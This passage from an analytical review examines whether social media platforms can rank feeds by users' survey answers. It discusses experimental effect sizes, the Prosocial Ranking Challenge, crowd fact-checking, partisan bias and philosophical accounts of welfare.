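Experiments have rarely found that people become more satisfied with a platform when they find more of the posts in their feeds worthwhile. Two platforms at the 2023 workshop used surveys about overall satisfaction to judge changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably.

The leaked Facebook documents give two examples. In 2018, the company overhauled its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments. In one long-running comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Other large comparisons of the same overhaul found effects on satisfaction with the feed that were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without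 it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

For broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation, Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of a ranking change at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects of this size require large experiments. As a rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it has this many people in each group:

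people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400 survey respondents per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. With a 2% response rate, a company would have to ask 8 million people in each group to detect the smaller effect.

The contrast with the gains on single posts comes partly from the units used. If the share of matching videos rose from 39% to 41% in Meta's test, that increase is also only about 0.04 standard deviations, because yes-or-no answers vary so much. The same change can look substantial as "5.4%" and negligible as "0.04 standard deviations".

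Even so, effects on well-being will probably be smaller, because a feed is one influence among many and swapping a few videos in a hundred changes it only slightly. One platform concluded from its experience that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly raise general well-being.

An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Videos about dieting may be harmless to most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder. If a change affects only 1% of users, by half a standard deviation each, the average effect is 0.005 standard deviations, which almost no experiment would detect.

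### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternatives to engagement ranking ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of people who visited Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The alternatives chose posts using automated classifiers and language models, not survey models, so the experiment tests what ranking by something other than engagement can achieve.

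The table compares each alternative with the normal feeds. The experience index combines four questions about the previous two weeks on each platform: whether people had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered "bad for the world". A lower index means worse experiences. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

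| Change to the feed | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience index (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† |
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
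| Add reliable news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
| Add political posts that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |

Polarisation, measured as the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compare this with the average increase in the United States over two and a half years, although the change was not significant at the 5% level on its own.

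Well-being did not measurably change. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes an average effect much larger than 0.04 in either direction. For these changes and these users, the result rules out all but small average effects, which many null results do not.

Adding news reduced polarisation the most but also worsened people's reported experiences the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued. They don't report separate results for the "bad for the world" question, so the lower experience index may reflect fewer meaningful connections rather than more harmful posts.

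The last alternative in the table is the closest to a survey model. A language model predicted whether average Democrats and average Republicans would find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging", and the feed replaced political posts with ones that scored well for both groups. This feed had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time on X by half a minute a day, from an average of about three minutes. The result is weak evidence against ranking by predicted answers, because the researchers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions against real people's judgments.

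The experiment probably underestimates what a platform could achieve, because it didn't change the feeds on participants' phones. Many participants also dropped out, and only 3,739 completed the final survey, though people with changed feeds were no more likely to stop answering than those with normal ones.

### Judging a model by its own survey

In Meta's Reels test, TikTok's tests and Kuaishou's test, better answers to the company's own survey count as a success. Because the answers are new, the tests can show whether the model finds videos that people rate more highly, but not whether the survey question is flawed. Satisfaction can rise because viewers are happy with videos that mislead them, as with flat-earth videos on YouTube.

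Errors from nonresponse can persist in the same way. Yu and colleagues report that complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44%, or by 3.9% when they weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse. They treat the larger figure as support for their method. But the weights came from the same model they had used to correct the training data. If that model was wrong about which users don't respond, it would have distorted the training and the evaluation in the same direction.

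Reports, dislikes and "not interested" clicks also fell at TikTok and Meta, which defenders of survey ranking can cite as evidence. In some respects these are better checks than survey answers, because users choose when to give them, the company records them for everybody, and nobody has to answer a question. Bakhshi and colleagues don't list the effect on their survey among the results of their live test, so the case for their model depends entirely on other measures. The fall in reported content was twelve times its margin of error, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

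However, TikTok's survey model uses signs of negative feedback as inputs, so it may have reduced reports mainly by avoiding the kinds of videos that people often report. If so, a model trained on reports alone might have done as well. TikTok chose reports and dislikes as a check because they correlate strongly with "inappropriate" answers, so these measures would tend to fall together. People who believe a false video also have no reason to report it.

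The most independent checks are outcomes that neither the survey nor the buttons measure directly. Facebook's 2020 test of "worth your time" on political posts reduced views of misinformation, and Meta's Reels test reduced integrity violations by 0.34%. Both results suggest that survey answers contain some information about quality. But the reduction in the Reels test is very small compared with the changes in the ratings, and Meta doesn't say whether chance could explain it.

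### Short trials and missing people

The tests at Meta and Kuaishou whose length was published lasted one or two weeks, but users can take much longer to react. When Facebook gave some people a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues estimate that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. The effect of a ranking change can also reverse over time, as it did when Facebook removed quality terms from its formula.

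Companies also decide which results the public sees. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes. If a team tracks twenty measures that a change does not affect, it should expect one of them to pass the usual 5% test by chance. This is hardly a concern for the result on reported content, but it is for the result on sessions, where the gain barely exceeded its margin of error. Facebook's unsuccessful test of strong demotion in 2020 is public only because reporters saw an internal document, and there may be many similar tests that remain unpublished.

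A third limit is that the test groups share one platform. If users with the new ranking share fewer angry posts, their friends with the old ranking will see fewer too, so the difference between the groups understates the ranking's effect. The tests also don't show how creators would respond to a ranking that applied to everyone. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to strengthen the benefits of better ranking. That seems plausible for creators who respond by making more constructive posts, though others may learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

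The experiments don't measure effects on people who don't use the platform. If a video inspires someone to burn a wasps' nest and the fire spreads to the shed of a neighbour who isn't a user, the neighbour's loss appears in neither group's results. This gap is modest when the question is whether a post is good for the viewer, but larger when the question is whether it is good for the world, because that question also covers the many people who don't use the platform.

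### Whether survey ranking costs retention

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey ranking helps retention. There is now some:

| Test | Length | Effect on people coming back |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, strong demotion of "bad for the world" posts | Not published | Fewer sessions |
| Facebook, milder demotion | Not published | No loss of sessions |
| Meta, "match your interests" | Not published | Gain, no figure |
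| Meta, "return for more posts like this" | 14 days | +0.030% sessions per user, if the figure is a percentage |
| TikTok, upgraded survey model | "Long-term" | +0.01% retention |
| Kuaishou, satisfaction survey | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% on a seven-day retention measure |

TikTok's figure is the only one from a test described as long-term. After adopting the upgrade, the company ran what it calls reversal experiments, which normally means removing a change for some users to measure its effect. The result covers only the improvement to the prediction network, so the survey model as a whole may have a larger effect. Yu and colleagues claim "significant gains" in daily active users from their survey work but give no figure.

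All the published gains are below 0.1%. On a service with a billion sessions a day, a 0.03% gain is 300,000 extra sessions a day, which a company would want. For a user who opens the app ten times a day, it is about one extra session a year.

These results suggest that survey ranking need not drive users away. When the survey term has a small weight, it does not seem to reduce use in the short term and may increase it slightly. But we would expect the same results if companies adjusted the weight until retention stopped falling and published the version they kept. Facebook's strong demotion is the only documented case of a company going further, and it led to fewer sessions.

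Independent evidence is mixed on whether improving a feed reduces the time people spend on it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new feeds reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X, so at least one large platform had not found the ranking that kept people longest. A company may therefore be able to improve its feed and gain users' time, but only until it runs out of changes that do both. To find how much weight it can give survey answers before reaching that point, it would have to test several weights for many months and publish all the results, including those for weights that lost users.

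## What people know and mean when they call a post bad for the world

Experiments can show that a change to a feed produces better survey answers, but how useful those answers are depends on what users know when they give them. Someone who calls a post bad for the world has just seen it, replies in a few seconds, and is judging its effects on people they will mostly never meet. They may be predicting those effects, expressing moral or political disapproval, or politely saying that they disliked the post.

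### What Americans say they have seen

The closest public evidence of what people have in mind comes from the *Social Media Index* (2023), a survey by the University of Southern California's Neely Center. The center first surveyed 1,965 US adults from a nationally representative panel between March and May 2023. The index covers 20 services, including email, text messages and online games. Among other questions about each service people use, the center asks whether in the past 28 days they have "witnessed or experienced content that you would consider bad for the world". The question gives "misleading, hateful, or unnecessarily divisive" content as possible examples.

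In the first wave, 31.3% of Twitter users and 27.7% of Facebook users had seen such content, compared with 2% on LinkedIn and 1.8% on FaceTime. In January 2025, it was 33% on X (formerly Twitter) and 25% on Facebook. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* found no significant change on any platform over the whole period.

After news outlets cited the survey, Twitter replied that more than 99% of what people see there is "healthy". *How User Experience Metrics Complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, a response from the survey's team, suggests that Twitter may have meant only that the content broke no rules. Twitter's figure is also a share of content, whereas Neely's is the share of people who remember seeing at least one bad post in four weeks. If everyone saw 100 posts a day and bad ones turned up at random, one bad post in 7,000 would be enough for a third of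 users to see one in that time. Neely's figures therefore cannot show what share of posts people would call bad in answer to Facebook's item-level question.

Some Twitter users described seeing misogyny, insults about people's bodies, "constant arguing between people", and a video of a fight at a trans rights rally. Most of these posts probably broke no rule, and the survey's team does not think companies should remove them.

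Politics was the most common topic, according to *What on social media is bad for the world?*, which covers the wave that ended in February 2024. About a quarter of X users had seen political content they considered bad for the world. The overall percentages for topics seem to contain a copying error, because they are identical to the percentages for expected effects and put local news ahead of politics.

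In that wave, about one in three adults had seen such content on at least one service. The last column of the table uses this figure to estimate how many of those people expected each effect.

| Expected effect | Share of all adults | Approximate share of those who saw such content |
|---|---|---|
| Misinform or mislead people | 22.7% | 68% |
| Increase hate, fear or anger between groups | 21.0% | 63% |
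| Increase political polarisation | 17.7% | 53% |
| Increase the risk of violence | 16.5% | 50% |

Most respondents seem to have been thinking of harm to society, but the survey had prompted them to. They chose effects from a list, and the three they chose most often closely match the three examples in the question. Facebook's question, as far as its wording is known, gave no examples, so its users had to decide for themselves what "bad for the world" meant.

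### Telling true posts from false ones

A forecast that a post will mislead people is right only if the post is false or misleading, other people believe it, and their beliefs make a difference. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can recognise false news.

On average, people can tell true news from false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. They rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. But fact-checkers had already identified the false stories, and these may have been easier to spot than most doubtful posts.

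Individuals still make many mistakes, which is a reason to average their answers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles from Facebook, which had selected for viral stories and ones its systems had flagged as likely to be misleading. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

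The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating of 22 laypeople, balanced by party and told who had published the article, correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) points out that comparing these two figures favors the crowd, because Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but compared each fact-checker with one colleague at a time. An average is more reliable than one person's ratings, so it produces higher correlations.

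A standard formula can put both on the same footing. If *r* is the typical correlation between two fact-checkers, one more fact-checker of the same kind would correlate with the average of *k* others at:

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.62 and *k* = 3, the result for a professional is about 0.72. The crowd's 0.66 is somewhat lower, but still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

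Crowds did worse on fresh news. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, asked ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Simple crowds agreed with the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional agreed with the others 72.8% of the time. In *A Modest Ox*, published in Tech Policy Press, the researchers suggest several reasons why the results differed. Many of the stories that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Godel and colleagues also took all their stories from low-quality sources, whose articles people find harder to judge.

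A survey in a feed usually appears while a story is still new, and respondents have no time to look anything up. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence* found that searching for evidence or reviewing it improved people's judgments and reduced their partisan bias. Averaged answers about a post's accuracy are therefore useful evidence, but weaker than a fact-checker's verdict. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that checking by users is valuable but cannot replace professionals.

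### Guessing how other people will react

A beekeeper who sees a post of a man burning a wasps' nest may be right about wasps but wrong to expect that another viewer will copy him. Davison, who named the "third-person effect", wrote that people "tend to overestimate the influence that mass communications have" on others. Many studies have followed, according to *The first-person effect*, a reanalysis of earlier research.

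Studies typically find that people expect undesirable media to affect others more than themselves. This gap suggests an error, but people may be underestimating the effect on themselves rather than exaggerating the effect on others.

People also tend to see misinformation as more dangerous when they think others are easily fooled. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States. The best predictor of how much danger people saw was the belief that others, especially those outside their family and friends, were worse than themselves at spotting misinformation. This is a correlation, and misinformation may be dangerous whatever people think of others. But two users who agree that a post is false may still disagree about whether it is bad for the world, because one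 of them thinks other people are more likely to believe it.

People also misjudge what other users do. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, participants believed on average that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news and that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. For most forms of harmful content, the real share was 3% to 7%. Someone who thinks half of all users share false news will probably expect a hoax to spread further than it does.

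Nobody can check these forecasts post by post. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, months of changes to people's feeds moved polarisation by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so the effect of a single post is far too small to measure. A company can test whether its respondents recognise false posts, but it has no comparable test of whether they are right about the harm a post does.

### Partisan answers

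Some respondents may not be predicting a post's effects when they call it bad for the world. When Neely asked people about experiences that had affected them personally, their complaints included both "the woke left" and intolerance of transgender people and racial minorities, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*. So people can give the same unfavourable answer about opposite kinds of post.

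Judgments about society can also change quickly along party lines. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 2,496 Twitter users in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Among Republican users, 21% said Twitter was mostly bad for American democracy, down from 60% in 2021, while Democrats had become more negative. The site had changed, but the two parties drew opposite conclusions about its effect on democracy. They disagreed less about social media in general, which 74% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats called bad for democracy in Pew Research Center (2022).

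Those questions were about whole platforms. Neely records respondents' political affiliation, but its reports on content that is bad for the world don't compare the parties' answers. The best evidence about single items comes from the experiments that Pfänder and Altay combined. In 14 of the papers, researchers varied which party a news story favoured. People were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other side, by 0.78 standard deviations, but they distinguished true from false news about equally well whichever side it favoured. Partisanship thus seems to make people doubt news that favours the other side about equally, whether it is true or false.

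Part of the penalty may be expressive, with people answering to support their side rather than to report what they believe. Researchers can test for this by paying people for correct answers, but there is no agreed correct answer to whether a post is "bad for the world". Allen and colleagues doubt that many raters distort their answers on purpose, because they think most Americans do not care enough about politics to do so. They also cite a study in which people identified trustworthy publishers about as well whether or not they were told that their ratings would affect what others saw.

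If both parties apply a similar penalty, much of it cancels out in a politically balanced sample. But a post's actual viewers are rarely balanced, so their survey results will tend to favour the side that the feed showed the post to more.

### Disliking a post and condemning it

Users' reports of seeing content that was "bad for the world" did not closely follow their own negative experiences, which suggests that they meant more than "I disliked this". In Neely's first wave, 31.3% of Twitter users had seen content that was bad for the world, but only 21.2% had experienced something that affected them negatively, so at least one user in ten reported the first without the second. Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, had the highest share of users who were affected negatively (26.1%), but not the highest share who saw content that was bad for the world. Many of its users were upset to learn about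 crimes nearby, but a follow-up study found that they still valued the information because it helped them think about staying safe.

This is good evidence that people distinguish harm to themselves from harm to the world. It is weaker evidence that they distinguish dislike from harm to the world, since someone can dislike a post without being harmed by it.

Research on censorship suggests that personal distaste influences whether people call a post bad for the world. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* found that people were more likely to support censoring sexual, alcohol-related and violent media if they themselves found it offensive. How offensive they thought others would find it did not reliably predict their support. But the paper also cites an analysis of 14 earlier studies, in which expected effects on others almost always predicted support for censorship better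 than expected effects on oneself. People who condemn a post may therefore sincerely believe that it harms others and also be reacting to their own disgust.

Users' dislike alone would be a poor guide to the posts platforms worry about. According to Cunningham, users often rate sensitive posts, such as those with nudity or abuse, more favourably than platforms had hoped. He gives no figures and calls the results mixed.

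Mark Zuckerberg gave a different account in 2018, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The two accounts could be true of different posts or people.

Someone who enjoys videos of street fights can also call them bad for the world. If many people answer this way, the question identifies posts that "would you like to see more?" would miss, which may be one reason Facebook kept the wording. The mix of reasons people have for calling a post bad for the world probably varies with the post. They are likely to judge a fake cancer cure mostly on its accuracy, but may judge a politician's speech mostly by how they vote.

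### What an average hides

Suppose 45% of a platform's users belong to political camp A, 45% to camp B, and 10% to a religious minority outside both. For each of three posts, the table shows the share of each group that would call it bad for the world. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Camp A | Camp B | Minority | Average of all users | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
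| Fake cancer cure | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Insult aimed at camp A | 75% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Joke about the minority | 10% | 10% | 90% | 18% | 10% | 90% |

The fake cure and the insult are rated equally bad on average, although only one of them divides the camps. The joke has the least harmful average rating of the three, even though nine in ten of the people it mocks object to it.

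A platform could require agreement by using the lowest score any group gives a post, so that a post does badly only if every group objects. Neither camp could then push down the other's posts on its own. The fake cure would keep its score of 40%, while the insult would fall to 5% and no longer be demoted. But the joke would also be rated less bad, at 10% instead of 18%. Using the highest group's score would protect the minority, but it would also let camp A suppress most criticism of itself.

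Allen and colleagues raise a similar concern about judging accuracy. Their balanced crowds suit the United States, where the two parties are about the same size. They warn that elsewhere a majority might approve falsehoods about a marginalised group.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between opponents indicates quality. An internal Facebook study from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than comments that drew engagement from one side. Twitter used the same principle in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. It prioritizes notes that appeal to people on both sides of whatever most divides users over a post. Twitter's researchers found that people rated these notes more helpful and that the notes were better at correcting false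 information. Neither study tested "bad for the world" answers.

Requiring agreement between camps is a weakness when a false claim favours one side. Suppose 70% of camp A and 15% of camp B say an election rumour favouring camp B is bad for the world. The lower share is only 15%, so the rumour is not demoted.

The platform could instead compare each camp's answers with its usual answers about similar posts. If camp A normally calls 60% of posts favouring camp B bad, and camp B normally calls 5% of them bad, both camps rate the rumour 10 points worse than usual. Pfänder and Altay's results suggest this could work, since people recognised false news about as well when it favoured their own side as when it didn't. None of the survey models that TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou have described makes this adjustment.

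Any such score needs separate estimates for each group. Few posts get enough survey answers to provide them, so the platform would have to use a model for most posts. If the model exaggerated the differences between groups, agreement would look rarer than it is.

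## Treating predicted answers as a measure of welfare

A user's survey answer can be sincere and well informed without showing that a post made anyone better off. Welfare is how well someone's life is going, and the user is answering about only one post, so a company has to make several inferences to treat higher predicted answers as a gain in welfare.

### Five inferences

Suppose a man with a sore back watches a stretching video and gives it five stars. The platform's model predicts that many similar viewers would do the same, so the platform shows them the video. Average predicted ratings go up, and the company concludes that its users are better off.

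| Inference | What it assumes | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| From the video's effect to the man's judgement | He can tell what the video did for him | The survey appears before he has tried the exercise |
| From his judgement to his answer | He answers sincerely and understands the question as the company does | He rates the presenter's jokes |
| From answers to predicted answers | The model's inputs capture what matters to people who never answered | The model doesn't know who has a slipped disc |
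| From predicted answers to an average | One person's "yes" is worth as much as another's, and good posts add up to a good feed | Mild approval from nine people outweighs an injury to the tenth |
| From the average to "people are better off" | The question asks about welfare, and nothing it leaves out gets worse | Viewers like their feeds more but sleep less |

A company can test some of these assumptions. It could ask the man again after a month, when he knows whether his back has improved. It can also compare predictions with survey answers it held back, although a typical correlation of 0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But somebody has to decide what welfare is before any test can establish that a question measures it.

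The fourth inference is about posts as well as people. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which reports on a 2020 workshop, almost all recommender systems in use score items one at a time. A simple news ranker might therefore fill its top ten places with stories about Donald Trump, each of them worth reading. Similarly, a viewer can watch ten videos that were each worth the time and still not have spent the evening well.

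### What welfare could be

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person better off. The main candidates are pleasure, getting what one wants, and having things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The table lists two versions of the theory about wants, because people sometimes want things by mistake.

| Theory | What makes the man better off | A question that would suit it |
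|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | He feels more pleasure or less pain | "How do you feel?", asked several times over the following weeks |
| Actual preferences | He gets what he wants | "Do you want to see more videos like this?" |
| Informed preferences | He gets what he would want if he knew the relevant facts | "Are you glad you saw this?", asked after a physiotherapist has told him whether the exercise works |
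| Objective goods | He gains something such as health, knowledge or friendship | Questions of fact, such as whether he can now lift a suitcase |

The platforms' questions fit these theories only roughly. A star rating could reflect either pleasure or preference. Viewers answering "Was this worth your time?" are meant to compare watching the video with whatever else they could have done, so their answers are closer to preference. As far as the published descriptions show, no platform tells viewers whether a video is accurate before asking them to rate it.

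The economist John Harsanyi, who defended the theory of informed preferences, rejects the pleasure theory in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He argues that people want to actually be loved and successful, and would not settle for a convincing illusion. Parents who make sacrifices for their children also mainly want their children's happiness, not their own. By this reasoning, a man who enjoys believing that a useless exercise is curing him is worse off than he feels.

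Harsanyi rejects people's actual preferences as a measure of their welfare. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for one medicine because he wrongly thinks it is the best, when a different one would cure him. Harsanyi measures the man's welfare by what he would want if he knew the facts, which is the other medicine. He treats both what people say and what they choose as evidence only of their actual preferences. On this theory, a five-star rating is therefore the same kind of evidence as a click, and both can reflect the same mistaken belief.

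To find out what a person would want if they knew more, Harsanyi suggests starting from the person's own aims and adding the facts, as a doctor does when assuming that patients want the medicine that works. Another way is to look at what knowledgeable people prefer. YouTube's practice of consulting doctors about health videos fits this advice better than its star ratings do. This practice doesn't necessarily overrule viewers. If a viewer wants his back to stop hurting, a physiotherapist's verdict on a video is better evidence than his own five-star rating of what he would want if he knew more.

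The same theory limits which user ratings a company may overrule. Harsanyi imagines a gifted young man who chooses to become a historian instead of a mathematician. In Harsanyi's view, onlookers may object that he has misjudged his abilities or job prospects, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is more valuable. A platform could likewise discount high ratings for a false health video, but it could not justify replacing slapstick with documentaries by claiming that documentaries are a higher form of entertainment.

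People who believe in objective goods might accept that justification. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whom Harsanyi criticises, argues that people want things like friendship because they understand that these things are good for them. Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who did not enjoy company. On Scanlon's view, even a fully informed user could be wrong about their own welfare. Harsanyi treats the user's own preferences as the final standard, though a quick answer may misstate them. The dispute matters less in practice, because both men draw on much the same list of what most people want. That list includes health, knowledge and close relationships, none of which a star rating measures directly.

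### The case for asking users

Surveys have a clear advantage over clicks if people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as proof that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

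In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all. It gets an average value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and for every video it gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each video, the chance that it still wants more is *q*. The chance that a video hooks the impulsive self is *p*. The averages for a session are then:

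videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the videos that the considered self wants, and the second covers those the user watches after having had enough. With invented values of 3 for *v* and 1 for *W*, four feeds would compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
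| More worth watching | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

A company that changes the original feed and sees sessions double in length can't tell whether it has doubled its users' welfare or halved it. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop using, sessions get longer until the considered self no longer opens the app, so engagement rises steadily and then suddenly collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference.

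A survey could distinguish the two feeds with ten-video sessions. If users answer as their considered selves, users of the feed more worth watching will usually say a video was worth their time. Users of the feed that is harder to stop will say no about half the time, because they watch five of the ten videos after they have had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys for this kind of check rather than for ranking posts, because platforms collect so few answers. A company could check whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the feed is probably valuable but hard to stop using. The company could also compare how long people want to spend on the platform with how long they do spend. But the researchers warn that minimising regretted time is a poor goal, because people who leave the platform no longer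 spend any time there to regret.

### A survey answer is behaviour too

This case for surveys depends on the considered self giving the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. A tap on a survey in the middle of a feed may also come from the impulsive self. It takes about a second and has no consequences that the user can see, whereas watching a video at least uses up some of the user's time.

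People's considered judgments can also be wrong. A nurse who thinks she should spend every spare minute improving herself might say that comedy clips are not worth her time, although they are the only rest she gets. A platform that took her answers at face value would show her mostly lectures. Harsanyi excludes preferences that people profess because they seem fashionable or sophisticated, even if people have convinced themselves that they hold them.

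Harsanyi's example of a divided person is a heavy smoker who has decided to quit but keeps smoking. He acts each time on the desire to smoke, which may feel stronger, but he would prefer to act on the desire to quit. Harsanyi accepts this as the smoker's genuine preference after adding that the smoker has sought medical help. On a social media platform, the equivalent would be a user who calls street-fight videos a waste of time and also mutes the accounts that post them. A survey collects only the statement, and few people use controls such as muting that would support it.

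The economist Amartya Sen made a more general objection in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists often assign a person a single ranking of options that is supposed to reflect the person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). A company makes the same mistake if it replaces clicks with survey answers as the user's single ranking. Sen argued for a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. The nurse, for example, might wish she cared less about self-improvement, and neither her clicks nor her ratings would show that.

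Defenders of surveys can ask the same people again the next day, outside the app and in different words, so they don't need to show that any single answer reveals the true preference. If most people still say the street-fight videos were a waste of time, the company has good reason to trust their answers over their clicks. But answers that change with the setting are poor evidence of a settled preference.

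### Why "good for the world" is different in kind

In an earlier essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi distinguishes personal from moral preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday life and give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences are those a person has in the possibly rare moments when they force themselves to give everyone's interests equal weight. The question "is this good for the world?" is, at least on the surface, about moral preferences, unlike "Was this worth your time?", which is about personal ones.

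To find out their moral preferences, Harsanyi says, people should imagine that they have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. A rational person would then choose whatever gives the highest average welfare:

social welfare = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Each *U* is one person's welfare, according to that person's own preferences. An answer to "worth your time" is evidence about a single *U*, so averaging these answers combines evidence about individuals into an estimate of average welfare. An answer to "good for the world" is already one person's estimate of the average *U*, and averaging these answers pools many people's estimates of the same quantity.

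Users' guesses about whether a post is good for the world are sometimes a better measure of welfare than their reports of whether it was worth their time. Suppose nine people enjoy a prank video and gain 1 unit of welfare each, while the victim of the prank loses 20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the video does more harm than good. Yet all nine viewers would say it was worth their time, and the victim may never see the survey. A viewer who realises how badly the victim took it could correctly call the video bad for the world. But viewers often know little about such effects, which makes their guesses less reliable.

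The example also assumes that one person's loss of 20 can be weighed against another person's gain of 1. Survey answers don't justify such comparisons. One viewer's four stars may mean the same as another's five, and yes-or-no answers don't show how strongly people feel. Harsanyi thinks that people can roughly compare welfare by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that they have to do so whenever they decide who in the family most needs the last of the food. This assumes that people who are alike in other respects have similar feelings, which he admits nobody can test directly. A survey model avoids the problem only by treating equal answers as equal amounts of welfare.

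Moral answers also may have nothing to do with the respondent's own welfare. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) explains the distinction Sen drew in "Rational Fools" between sympathy and commitment. Someone who feels ill on learning that others are being tortured has sympathy, because others' suffering lowers their own welfare. Commitment is a reason for acting that does not depend on one's own welfare.

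A company that counts every avoided "bad for the world" answer as a benefit to the user will exaggerate how much its users have gained, because people can give that answer about posts that barely affect them. Suppose two people call a video of a man beating a dog bad for the world. One lies awake thinking about it, while the other feels little but believes that nobody should spread such videos. If the platform hides similar videos from both, the first will sleep better, but the second will gain nothing, despite approving of the change.

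### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that preferences about other people's lives should not count when a government adds up what its citizens want. He called these "external" preferences. If the government counts them alongside what people want for themselves, some people in effect count more than once.

A feed could do the same. Suppose 55 of 100 users would rather watch ballet clips and 45 would rather watch football. Twenty of the ballet fans also call football clips good for the world because they believe football is good for young people. If the value formula adds these 20 answers to the personal ones, football wins 65 to 55, even though most users would rather watch ballet. External preferences can also be hostile. If 20 football fans considered ballet corrupting and the formula subtracted their answers, ballet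 would fall from 55 to 35 and lose again.

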